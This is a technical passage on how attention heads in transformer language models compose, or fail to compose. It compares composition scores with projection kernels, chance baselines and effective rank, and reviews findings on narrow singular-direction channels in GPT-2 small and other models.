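- Token embeddings, and the final matrix that produces the scores for the next token, mostly use a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. This leaves most of the others free.
- Some neurons and heads may clear space by reading a signal and writing its negative. Two heads with overlapping subspaces might then fail to interact because a component between them erased the signal.

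The evidence for erasure was tentative. The researchers found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrices.

### Effective rank

A head that relies on fewer than 64 directions is easier for other heads to miss. If heads used only 32 dimensions each, 24 orthogonal subspaces would fit in GPT-2 small's residual stream, and two random ones would overlap by 1.33 out of 32 on average. An overlap of zero would be 24 standard deviations below that average, compared with 49 for 64-dimensional subspaces. The gap shrinks to about 6 standard deviations with eight dimensions and 0.7 with one. Single directions placed at random are therefore often nearly orthogonal, while 64-dimensional subspaces almost never are.

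Effective rank describes how many directions carry most of a matrix's strength, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Yamagiwa and colleagues use a formula based on entropy, and *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) uses a threshold on the squared singular values. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, use a threshold on the singular values themselves, which they call pseudo-rank. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses stable rank. The measures can differ considerably even for a matrix with just two singular values, 3 and 1:

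| Measure | Definition | Result for 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based | exp(−Σ p log p), where p is each singular value's share of their sum | 1.75 |
| Squared threshold | the fewest singular values whose squares make up a chosen share of the total, here 90% | 1 |
| Pseudo-rank | the fewest singular values that make up 95% of their sum, as a fraction of all of them | 2 out of 2 |
| Stable rank | the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square | 1.11 |

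In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that all four weight matrices of every head have rank 64. The mean effective rank was also relatively close to 64, though some heads had noticeably lower values, particularly for W_O. These results seem at odds with Wang's observation that many of a head's directions may be weak.

Part of the difference may come from whether one measures the separate factors or their products. If W_O and W_V both have singular values of 3 and 1, and their strong directions line up, W_OV has singular values of 9 and 1. Its entropy-based effective rank is 1.38, compared with 1.75 for each factor. A head's four matrices can therefore each use their directions fairly evenly while the head still moves most of its information through a few directions.

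### Weight decay

One possible cause of low effective rank is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Kobayashi and colleagues show that it has a particular effect on attention heads because their QK and OV matrices are each a product of two factors.

An example with single numbers shows why. Suppose a model stores a number s as a product ab, and weight decay, in a simplified setting, adds a penalty of ½(a² + b²). The penalty is smallest when a = b = √s, where it equals s. If the model stored s directly, the penalty would be ½s², which shrinks much faster as s approaches zero. Weight decay therefore penalizes small values relatively more when they are stored as products.

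The same holds for matrices. For a product AB^T, the penalty ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is always at least the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the product's singular values. The two are equal when A^T A = B^T B, and Kobayashi and colleagues prove that this condition holds at every local minimum of the penalised loss. They also prove that the gap between the penalty and the nuclear norm shrinks exponentially in an idealised version of training, so the pressure towards low rank can begin long before training ends.

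A penalty on the nuclear norm can remove weak directions entirely. In a simple linear network that Kobayashi and colleagues solve exactly, a penalty of strength λ subtracts λ from each singular value and sets those below λ to zero. With λ = 0.4, singular values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 become 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the rank falls from 5 to 3. If the network used a single matrix instead of a product, the same penalty would divide every value by 1.4 and the rank would stay at 5.

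To test this in language models, Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay in the attention layers. Stronger decay lowered the pseudo-rank of both the QK and OV matrices, and even the common setting of 0.1 had a noticeable effect. The models predicted text best at 0.1 and slightly worse at 0.25, so some reduction in rank appears compatible with good performance. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they mainly checked whether the paired factors were balanced, as the theory predicts. The factors mostly were, which is only indirect evidence that weight decay lowered the rank.

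Later results suggest that the effect is small at ordinary settings. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters and found that a weight decay of 0.1 left the attention matrices nearly full rank. The same was true of the fully trained, published OLMo-2 model of that size. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK matrices, while the OV matrices stayed close to full rank. In models based on Llama 2, the rank of the OV matrices held steady at decays up to 1.0. Above that, both the rank and the models' performance collapsed.

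Strong weight decay could make Q- and K-composition easier to avoid by reducing the number of dimensions later heads read from, even if earlier heads still write to nearly all of their 64 dimensions. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, Han and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that reading or writing leaves heads much extra room to miss one another.

### Shared keys and values

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads in a layer share one W_K and W_V but each has its own W_Q and W_O. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has 14 heads per layer but only two sets of key and value matrices, so seven heads share each set.

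If an earlier head's write subspace is orthogonal to one of these shared W_K matrices, that head has zero K-composition with all seven heads that use the matrix. The same applies to W_V and V-composition. Counting these as seven separate pairs counts the same geometric fact seven times. Q-composition can still differ among the seven heads because each has its own W_Q.

Sharing also leaves more of the stream unread. The keys of 14 heads could together read all 896 dimensions if each head had its own matrix, but two shared matrices read at most 128, so no head in the layer reads the remaining 768 or more through its keys. The same is true of the values. This gives an earlier head much more room to avoid K- or V-composition with an entire layer. The chance overlap for any single pair of heads is still 4.57, however, because each shared matrix still has 64 columns.

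Some models use multi-query attention, in which all heads in a layer share a single set of keys and values. Yamagiwa and colleagues caution that their method assumes separate matrices for each head and may not apply directly to models whose heads share them.

### Activations that fill few dimensions

The counts so far assume that heads can use the whole width of the stream. If the vectors in a running model occupy only some of the stream's dimensions, heads that use those vectors have less room to avoid one another. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, examined a 150-million-parameter model with a width of 1,024 after a short training run. At seven depths in the model, they subtracted the token embeddings from the stream, which left mainly what the layers had added. At each depth, about 250 dimensions held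 at least 99% of the total squared length of the remaining vectors.

Two random 64-dimensional subspaces overlap by 4 on average in 1,024 dimensions, but by about 16.4 in 250. If heads read and wrote only within those 250 dimensions, a read subspace at the chance level would capture about a quarter of what an earlier head added, instead of a sixteenth. However, the dimensions in use may change with depth. Janson and colleagues trained the model to compress the stream at each of the seven points and found mean angles of 53 to 72 degrees between the resulting subspaces. Subspaces at neighbouring points overlapped most.

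A direction that holds little of an activation's squared length can still affect the model's predictions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) therefore measured how many dimensions were needed to recover over 99% of the performance lost when an activation was set to zero. The residual stream needed 96.9% of its dimensions, while attention outputs needed only 39.1%. By this measure, attention outputs are low-dimensional even though the residual stream they are added to is not. The paper attributes much of this low dimensionality to the output matrix W_O, and suggests that the subspaces of different heads overlap.

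In GPT-2 small, 39.1% of the width would be about 300 dimensions. If the 12 heads of one layer wrote only within those 300, the bound derived above would put the average overlap between their write subspaces at about 9 or more, although the full stream has room for all 12 to be orthogonal. A later head whose read subspace lay at random within the same 300 dimensions would overlap with each write subspace by about 13.7, compared with a chance level of 5.33 in the full stream. The remaining 468 dimensions would contain none of that layer's output, so a later head that read only from them would miss all 12 heads.

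Activations inside the heads also appear to use few directions. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* reports low stable ranks for the queries, keys and values in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with queries and keys slightly lower than values. Stable rank depends heavily on the largest singular value, though, so one dominant direction can make it low even when many weaker directions carry information. Two heads could compose through one of those weaker directions.

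## Scores that measure how much two heads overlap

Trained heads almost never meet the condition for zero composition exactly, so analysts need a score for how close a pair comes to it. The two main options are the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, and the projection kernel. Both identify the same pairs as exactly orthogonal, provided the heads' weight matrices have full rank. For other pairs they can differ sharply, because only the composition score accounts for how strongly each head uses each direction.

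### The composition score

The composition score divides the size of the product RW by the sizes of its two factors, all measured with the Frobenius norm:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

As before, W is the earlier head's OV matrix, and R is the later head's reading matrix for queries, keys or values. Each pair of heads has three scores, one for each choice of R. Doubling every weight in W doubles the fraction's numerator and denominator, so the overall scale of the weights doesn't affect the score.

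The singular value decompositions of R and W show what the score measures. Let R have singular values σ_k and read directions v_k, and W have singular values s_l and write directions u_l.

1. Multiplying R by W gives one term for each combination of a read direction and a write direction. The size of the term is σ_k s_l |cos θ_kl|, where θ_kl is the angle between v_k and u_l.
2. These terms are orthogonal to one another as matrices, so the squared norm of RW is the sum of their squared sizes, Σ σ_k² s_l² cos² θ_kl.
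3. The squared norms of R and W are Σ σ_k² and Σ s_l². Dividing by both gives

C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

Here p_k is the share of the reader's total squared strength that lies in direction v_k, and q_l is the same share for the writer's direction u_l. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. The weights are largest when the earlier head writes strongly in direction u_l and the later head reads strongly from direction v_k.

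Wang shows that the score's main properties follow from this formula. C is between 0 and 1, and is 0 only when the subspaces are orthogonal. It is 1 only if both matrices have rank one and their single directions coincide, because two orthogonal read directions cannot both line up with the same write direction. If we rotate one head's subspace at random, each squared cosine averages 1/d, so C² averages exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values. In GPT-2 small, this corresponds to a score of 1/√768, or about 0.036.

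### Why the score is not a percentage

For many pairs of heads, a composition score of 0.1 would be close to the highest value possible, rather than 10% of it. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each use 64 directions with equal strength. Every p_k and q_l is then 1/64, and C² is the projection kernel divided by 64².

| Relation between the two subspaces | Projection kernel, out of 64 | Composition score |
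|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0 | 0 |
| One shared direction, the rest orthogonal | 1 | 0.016 |
| Random (chance level) | 5.33 | 0.036 |
| Half the directions shared, the rest orthogonal | 32 | 0.088 |
| Identical | 64 | 0.125 |

Complete overlap gives a score of only 0.125, about 3.5 times the chance level. The score can be higher only if the heads concentrate their strength in fewer directions. For example, if each head had half its squared strength in a single direction, and the two directions coincided, the score would be at least 0.5.

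The same score can therefore describe very different pairs. For the evenly weighted heads, 0.125 means the later head reads everything the earlier one writes, whereas for the concentrated heads, two main directions about 76 degrees apart could produce that score even if all the other directions were orthogonal. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without the singular values, or at least a comparison with chance for the same pair.

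### Measuring distance from chance

The average of C² under random rotation is the same for every pair, but the spread around it is not. Wang gives the exact variance, which in terms of the shares is

Var(C²) = 2 (Σ p_k² − 1/d)(Σ q_l² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2))

The sum Σ p_k² is 1/64 for a head that uses 64 directions equally and 1 for a head that uses only one. Scores for concentrated heads therefore vary more by chance and must differ more from 1/d to be statistically significant. Wang reports each pair's z-score, which is how many standard deviations its C² lies above or below 1/d.

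Wang also simulated 4,000 random rotations for heads 4.7 and 8.10 of GPT-2 small. The simulated mean and standard deviation matched the formulas, and the distribution was nearly symmetric. The trained pair's score was 15.7 standard deviations above chance.

The four-dimensional example from earlier shows how little a chance-level score may mean on its own. If we let its later head write to the last two entries of the stream, with W_O = [e3, e4], the scores are:

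| Kind | Composition score | Projection kernel, out of 2 | Standard deviations from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| K | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| V | 0.35 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Chance level | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The z-score measures how far the overlap between two heads is from chance, not how much passes between them. The Q-composition score is exactly at chance, yet the earlier head's output raised the later head's attention weight on position 2 from 0.20 to 0.94. This is possible because even random subspaces overlap a great deal in four dimensions. The V-composition score is below chance, even though the earlier head clearly changed the value. The table also shows that exact orthogonality is only 3 standard deviations below chance in this tiny stream, compared with 49 for evenly weighted heads in GPT-2 small.

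Elhage and colleagues corrected for chance by subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shape from each score before plotting it. A zero in their diagrams therefore means that two heads overlap as much as random matrices do on average, not that the heads are orthogonal.

An overlap score far from chance does not show that two heads interact. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the value subspaces of earlier heads with the write subspaces of later heads, a combination that corresponds to no direct path between the heads. This combination was the closest to random of all those they tried, but the spread of its overlaps still differed noticeably from the formula. They therefore advise caution with significance tests based on random subspaces.

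### Calculating the score correctly

Computing RW directly means multiplying two 768 by 768 matrices for each of the 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small, three times over. Wang avoids this by working with the heads' original matrices. For K-composition, let X = W_K,r^T W_O,w, the 64 by 64 matrix that appeared in the condition for zero composition. Then

‖RW‖² = trace(X^T (W_Q,r^T W_Q,r) X (W_V,w^T W_V,w))

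Every factor in this expression is a 64-by-64 matrix. On one consumer graphics card, computing all three sets of scores takes 0.1 seconds for GPT-2 small and 14 seconds for Pythia-6.9B.

The shortcut works because moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other does not change the trace. The same move can change the Frobenius norm, but the software Elhage and colleagues used for their original composition diagram mistakenly applied it when computing that norm.

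Such a mistake can give a score of 0 to two heads that match perfectly. Suppose each read or write uses a single direction. The earlier head reads e1 and writes e2, and the later head's key reads e2 while its query reads e3. The key reads exactly what the earlier head writes, so the correct K-composition score is 1. The reordered product contains the dot product of e1 and e3, which is zero, so the faulty score is 0.

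Scores also depend on how an analyst treats layer normalisation. Wang merges the normalisation's fixed linear part into the reading matrices and subtracts the mean from everything components write. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that composition scores in GPT-2 small changed substantially after this kind of preprocessing, so scores from raw and preprocessed weights are not directly comparable.

### Counting dimensions and changing the denominator

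The fraction of written dimensions that the later head responds to gave sensible scores in the four-dimensional example, but it fails for trained heads because their matrices have full numerical rank. In GPT-2 small, the later head maps a 704-dimensional subspace to zero, and the earlier head writes to a 64-dimensional one. These dimensions add up to exactly 768, the size of the residual stream, so the two subspaces generally share only the zero vector. The later head then responds at least slightly to every direction the earlier head writes, so nearly every pair gets the maximum score, including pairs that are almost orthogonal.

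The researchers Nick Turner and Jack Strand addressed a different problem, the composition score's low and variable maximum. They replaced ‖R‖ ‖W‖ with the largest value that ‖RW‖ could take for the given singular values:

√(σ_1² s_1² + σ_2² s_2² + …)

Both lists run from largest to smallest. The score now reaches 1 whenever the strongest read direction coincides with the strongest write direction, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. For two evenly weighted 64-dimensional heads, the score for complete overlap rises from 0.125 to 1, and the chance-level score rises from 0.036 to 0.289.

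The tighter denominator makes a high score easier to interpret, but it also makes the chance level vary from pair to pair. The z-score is the same with either denominator. Rotating a subspace does not change the singular values, so both denominators are constant for a given pair, and dividing by a constant does not change how many standard deviations the squared score is from its mean.

Wang defends the original denominator with an extreme case in which R and W are both the identity matrix. The reader then receives everything the writer sends, but the composition score is exactly the chance level, 1/√d. With Turner and Strand's denominator, the score would be 1. Wang considers the chance-level score correct because a pair that communicates equally over every direction shows no selective alignment. This reasoning suits a search for unusually strong connections better than a claim of no composition,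 since a pair can score at chance even when the reader receives everything. No real head can be this extreme, because its rank is at most 64.

### Principal angles and the projection kernel

The projection kernel compares only the subspaces, which we can describe through their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors orthogonal to the two that gave the first, and so on, until there are as many angles as dimensions. The projection kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

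PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_m

To compute the projection kernel, we take a matrix U whose columns are orthogonal unit vectors spanning one subspace, and a matrix U′ that does the same for the other. The singular values of U^T U′ are the cosines of the principal angles, so the kernel is the squared Frobenius norm of U^T U′. In the four-dimensional example, the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees for queries, 90 and 90 for keys, and 45 and 90 for values.

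Yamagiwa and colleagues also show that the projection kernel can be written in terms of the composition score C. If we replace R and W with the projection matrices onto their subspaces, whose non-zero singular values all equal 1, the projection kernel is (mC)², where m is the dimension of the subspaces. The two measures therefore differ only in that the composition score also depends on the singular values of R and W.

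The effect can be large. In the next table, each head uses two directions of a four-dimensional stream, with singular values of 3 and 1.

| Arrangement | Share of dimensions read | Composition score | With the tighter denominator | Projection kernel, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong meets strong, weak meets weak | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong meets weak, weak meets strong | 1 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 2 |
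| Only the strong directions meet | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Only the weak directions meet | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Chance level | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 |

In the second row, the subspaces are identical, but the composition score is below chance because each head is weak in the directions where the other is strong. The third and fourth rows have the same projection kernel, but their composition scores differ by a factor of nine.

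### The case for ignoring strength

Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a few dominant directions. They examined all 4,096 combinations of a read and a write direction for the highest-scoring head pairs in GPT-2 small. Typically, about 10 to 100 combinations accounted for most of C², while the projection kernel depended on many more.

They also object that the composition score can change if we insert an invertible matrix A and its inverse between R and W, although the product RW stays the same. This is true, but the projection kernel has the same limitation, because only rotations are certain to leave the angles between subspaces unchanged.

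The second objection is that, for V-composition, pairs of heads with larger weight norms tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.386. Scaling a head's weights does not change the score, so the heads with larger norms must differ in some other way, such as in their directions or in how they distribute strength among those directions.

The main evidence for the projection kernel comes from heads with known functions. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Yamagiwa and colleagues looked at K-composition between each of the two clearest previous-token heads and the clearest induction head. The projection kernel was large for both pairs and small for all others they examined. The composition score was large for only one of the two pairs and relatively high for many others.

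Across all 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small, the rank correlations between the two measures were 0.885 for Q-composition, 0.844 for K-composition and 0.866 for V-composition. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fell to −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186. Part of this drop probably comes from the selection itself, because a pair can qualify by scoring high on only one measure. Still, an analyst who looks only at the strongest connections would get quite different lists from the two measures.

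The researchers then tested which lists contain more of the 36 heads, out of the model's 144, that are annotated as part of the indirect-object circuit or related groups. They ranked pairs by each score and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is high if the annotated heads appear near the top of the ranking with few others among them. A random ranking would give roughly 0.25, the share of heads that are annotated. They repeated the test in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct with annotations from other work.

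| Score | GPT-2 small, Q | GPT-2 small, K | GPT-2 small, V | GPT-2 small, average | BLOOM-560M, average | Qwen2-0.5B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
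| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures of how alike two matrices are. The simplified composition score uses only the two adjacent matrices where the heads connect, such as W_O and W_Q for Q-composition, instead of the full OV and QK matrices.

The projection kernel has the best average in all three models, but other scores beat it for V-composition. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity do so in GPT-2 small and BLOOM-560M, and the ordinary composition score does so in Qwen2-0.5B. Ignoring strength seems to explain only part of the projection kernel's improvement over the ordinary score. The simplified score keeps the singular values of the two matrices it uses, but by leaving out the other two it still achieves about 30% of that gain in GPT-2 small, about half in Qwen2-0.5B and about two thirds in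 BLOOM-560M.

The test also measures only whether a score ranks annotated heads highly, not whether the specific pairs interact. The composition score's top pairs included many early heads without annotations, which the test counts as errors even if those heads compose strongly. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships that these annotations leave out. The projection kernel misses some known links. Among its 20 strongest pairs for V-composition in GPT-2 small, only one joined two annotated heads, and it was not one of the links from duplicate-token to inhibition heads.

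### The case for keeping it

Wang objects that the projection kernel discards the singular values, which determine how strongly a head transmits or receives along each direction. Two heads that share only weak directions can have the same projection kernel as two that share their strongest ones, as in the third and fourth rows of the table above. The projection kernel for keys is also computed from W_K alone, so it counts directions that don't affect the attention score for any query.

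The composition score can also recover known circuits. Wang computed it on preprocessed weights and found that, for each of the five induction heads in GPT-2 small, the earlier head with the highest K-composition score was the previous-token head 4.11. The poor results in the annotation test therefore do not show that singular values are only noise.

The composition score keeps the singular values, but it still doesn't measure what happens when the model runs. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the Frobenius norm of a matrix describes the typical length of its output when inputs are spread evenly over all directions. Real activations are not spread evenly, so a direction with a small singular value can still carry a large signal if the earlier head's input is concentrated there.

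One possible remedy is to weight the matrices by real data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this in its Data-weighted Subspace Similarity, which is based on the cosine between matrices treated as long lists of numbers. The paper uses it to compare the subspaces of heads in the same layer, with similarly weighted random matrices as the baseline. Without data weighting, the OV matrices overlapped about as much as random ones, except for those of heads 1.1 and 1.2. Heads in the same layer cannot compose, so these results do not concern composition, but an analyst could weight the product RW in a similar way.

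### Choosing a score for a claim of no composition

The annotation test concerns the highest-ranked pairs, but a claim that two heads do not compose is about the lowest-ranked ones. The composition score is the better starting point for that claim because it measures the size of RW, the product that must be zero. An analyst should report it separately for queries, keys and values, along with the pair's chance distribution. The projection kernel alone could be misleading. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small share one direction, which holds half of each head's squared strength, and their other 63 directions are orthogonal. The projection kernel is 1, about 40 standard deviations below chance, but the composition score is 0.5, nearly 14 times the chance level.

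Two heads can have a low composition score even if their subspaces are identical, as long as each head is weak in the directions where the other is strong. To attribute the missing composition to orthogonality, an analyst therefore also needs a projection kernel close to zero, not just below chance. The projection kernel is a sum of squared cosines, so no single squared cosine can exceed it. A kernel of 0.01 thus guarantees that at most 1% of the squared length of anything the earlier head writes lies in the later head's read subspace. A kernel of 1 is far below the chance level of 5.33, but it still allows the two heads to share one direction completely.

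## One-dimensional channels hidden behind a low overall score

Two heads can be orthogonal in 63 of their 64 directions and still pass a strong signal through the remaining one. This is the hardest case for any claim that two heads do not compose, because an overall score averages the shared direction with all the others. Merullo and colleagues were the first to show that trained heads use such narrow channels. In GPT-2 small, they found heads that interact mainly through one or two directions despite unremarkable overall composition scores.

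### How the total dilutes a shared direction

Part k of an earlier head's OV matrix, one of its 64 rank-one parts, writes only along the direction u_k, with strength s_k. Its composition score with a reading matrix R is therefore

C_k = s_k ‖R u_k‖ / (s_k ‖R‖) = ‖R u_k‖ / ‖R‖

The strength cancels, so a weak part can score as high as a strong one. The squared score of the whole head is a weighted average over its parts:

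C² = q_1 C_1² + q_2 C_2² + … + q_64 C_64²

As before, q_k is the share of the head's squared strength that lies in part k.

Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each use 64 directions with equal strength and share exactly one. The later head has 1/64 of its squared strength in that direction, so the shared part has a squared score of 1/64 and a score of 0.125. But this part has a weight of only 1/64 in the average, so the other 63 parts largely determine the result.

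| Composition score | Other 63 directions orthogonal | Other 63 directions random |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part alone | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Typical other part | 0 | 0.036 |
| Whole matrix | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| Chance level | 0.036 | 0.036 |

If the other directions are orthogonal, the whole-matrix score is less than half the chance level, even though the later head reads everything the earlier one writes along the shared direction. If the other directions are random, the shared part scores about 3.5 times the chance level but raises the total by only 8%. That total is 7.8 standard deviations above chance, so a significance test would detect it. But the test could not distinguish one strong channel from a slight excess spread over all 64 directions. The pair would also rank well below heads 4.7 and 8.10, which score 15.7 standard deviations above chance.

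Splitting only the earlier head can also fail. If the shared direction holds just 0.1% of the later head's squared strength, the shared part scores 0.032, below the chance average of 0.036. Splitting both heads solves this, because the score for two single directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the shared direction. But it also produces 4,096 pairs to search, and the highest cosine among that many random pairs is typically about 0.14. An analyst who reports the highest score therefore has to compare it with that figure, not with the chance average.

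### The channel from the inhibition heads to the name mover

Merullo and colleagues tested the whole-matrix score on pairs of heads already known to be linked, but these pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head. They then split each earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 parts and scored each part separately. They label a part by adding a third number to the head's name, counting from zero in order of decreasing strength, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest part of head 8.6.

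Part 8.6.2's score with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the mean for the parts of head 8.6. The standard deviation was calculated across those parts, not across random rotations. A single value among 64 can be at most about 7.9 standard deviations above their mean, so a result of five means one part dominates. The other inhibition heads showed the same pattern. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two outlying parts, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, in its V-composition scores with the inhibition heads.

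To test whether the model depends on these parts, the researchers edited the weights. They set one singular value of an inhibition head's OV matrix to zero and split the result back into an output matrix and a value matrix, which left the other 63 parts unchanged. They then measured the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name, and ranges from −1 to 1. Removing the highest-scoring part generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the edit had little effect on its own.

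A drop of 7 to 14% is modest, but each edit left the other three inhibition heads intact. A second experiment changed all four inhibition heads at once. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring part of each head, the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so four directions preserved almost half of the effect. When they instead kept only the part with the largest singular value, the score fell to 0.04. The direction with the largest singular value in a head is therefore not necessarily the one that matters to a particular later head.

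### What the channel carries

Merullo and colleagues next replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a chosen multiple of the direction that one part writes. This bypasses the head's attention, so its output doesn't depend on the names in the sentence. They used 200 sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first.

Scaling part 8.10.1 in one direction made the mover head avoid the first name, and scaling it in the other direction made the head avoid the second. This happened whichever name was correct, so the part carries a position in the sentence rather than a name's identity. Neither directions from randomly chosen heads nor parts outside the channel had this effect. Adding or removing the two duplicate-token directions at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads read the stream, also changed which name the mover head avoided.

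Interventions like these, which push activations along a direction, can change behaviour through a route the model does not normally use. To address this concern, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signal in the inhibition channels between minimally different sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and flipped its answer in 35% of cases. An earlier study of this problem had reported −8% and 0% for a baseline direction, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for the task. The channels' results come close to those of the optimised direction, even though Merullo and colleagues identified the channels from the weights.

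The same channel affects other tasks, including one in which the model reads a list of objects, then a second list with one object left out, and has to name the missing one. Setting three inhibition parts to values suited to the correct object's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The three values define a three-dimensional space, and its regions for different object positions began to break up at around nine or ten objects. The intervention uses the position of the right answer, so it measures what the channel can carry and is not a practical fix.

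Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160M, where part 6.6.2 dominates the link from an inhibition head to a mover head. But a high score does not guarantee a large effect. In GPT-2 small, part 8.3.0 had the highest score with mover head 9.9 of any part in the model, yet steering along its direction raised the mover head's average attention to the expected token only from 9% to 12%, and the effect was inconsistent across texts.

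### No single channel for induction

For K-composition, the researchers found no part that stood out in the link from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5. Induction depends on this kind of link, so the channel may span more than one dimension. Whole-head measures support this, because head 4.11 scores high with induction heads on both Wang's composition scores and the projection kernels of Yamagiwa and colleagues. But it also has high projection kernels with many other later heads, so this overlap is not specific to induction.

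*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) reports that previous-token and induction heads share a low-rank subspace. Removing that subspace from the attention calculation and keeping only that subspace had opposite effects on accuracy. Shuffling the QK matrices among induction heads, or the OV matrices among previous-token heads, did not greatly reduce the model's predicted probabilities, which suggests that many pairs of heads use the same subspace.

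The difference probably arises because the two cases involve different amounts of information. An inhibition signal only has to indicate the first or the second name, which one number can do. An induction head has to match any token in the vocabulary, which takes many more directions. K-composition can therefore be strong without any single part standing out, and a search for outlying parts would miss it.

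### Several computations within one head

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied the decomposition to every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. They gave each singular direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while pushing as many as possible towards zero. On the indirect-object task, about 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values instead reproduced the model's predictions much less well.

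Name-mover head 9.6 appears to carry out several separate computations:

- The 7th singular direction separates names from action words, with average activations of +3.52 and −4.44.
- The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one example the first "Kevin" scored 5.22 and the second 2.07.
- The strongest responds almost exclusively to the first token of the text.

An earlier head could therefore affect one of these computations without affecting the others. The result for the 28th direction also shows that a direction far down the list can have a recognisable function. The pruning has limits, however. On a number-comparison task, Ahmad and colleagues kept fewer than 5% of the directions, and the pruned model's exact-match score was only 0.33.

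### Tracing signals along singular vectors

Merullo and colleagues picked out one or two parts by hand, mostly from the weights alone. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, let the text determine which directions matter. They start from the later head and split its attention score into 64 terms, one for each singular value σ_k of its QK matrix:

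x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

Here u_k and v_k are the QK matrix's directions on the query and key sides. For each pair of positions, Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remain, and often just two or three. They then measure how much each earlier head wrote along the remaining directions.

With all 64 directions included, many heads in the middle layers seemed to contribute to name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the inhibition heads did not stand out. Keeping only the selected directions made known links visible. Head 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 stood out for 9.9 as well. Subtracting the selected part of an earlier head's output made the model worse at the task for almost all the links tested, and adding more of it made the model better.

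The number of directions varied with the head's function. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one direction when attending to a token, whereas duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, as expected for a head that compares whole tokens. The result for 4.11 concerns what the head reads, so the channel from its output to the induction heads could still be wide.

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella turned this into a search for a small set of earlier components, and a small subspace, without which a head would not have attended to a given token. They also describe control signals that cause heads to place their attention on the first token, in a poster on the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*

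Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the search by testing every combination of one earlier component and one singular direction. They estimated each combination's effect on the attention weight, then removed the most influential combinations until the weight fell below a threshold. For the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, this reduced the average number of links in a circuit from 7,086 to 215. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most signals used a single direction. The method also works in models with rotary position embeddings, for which Merullo and colleagues could not calculate Q- and K-composition scores. It applies the rotation to the stream vectors, so each head still has a single QK matrix.

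When Franco and colleagues gave the models the indirect-object task in several languages, the circuits used the same components across languages but often different directions. A direction that carries no signal on one set of texts may therefore carry one on another.

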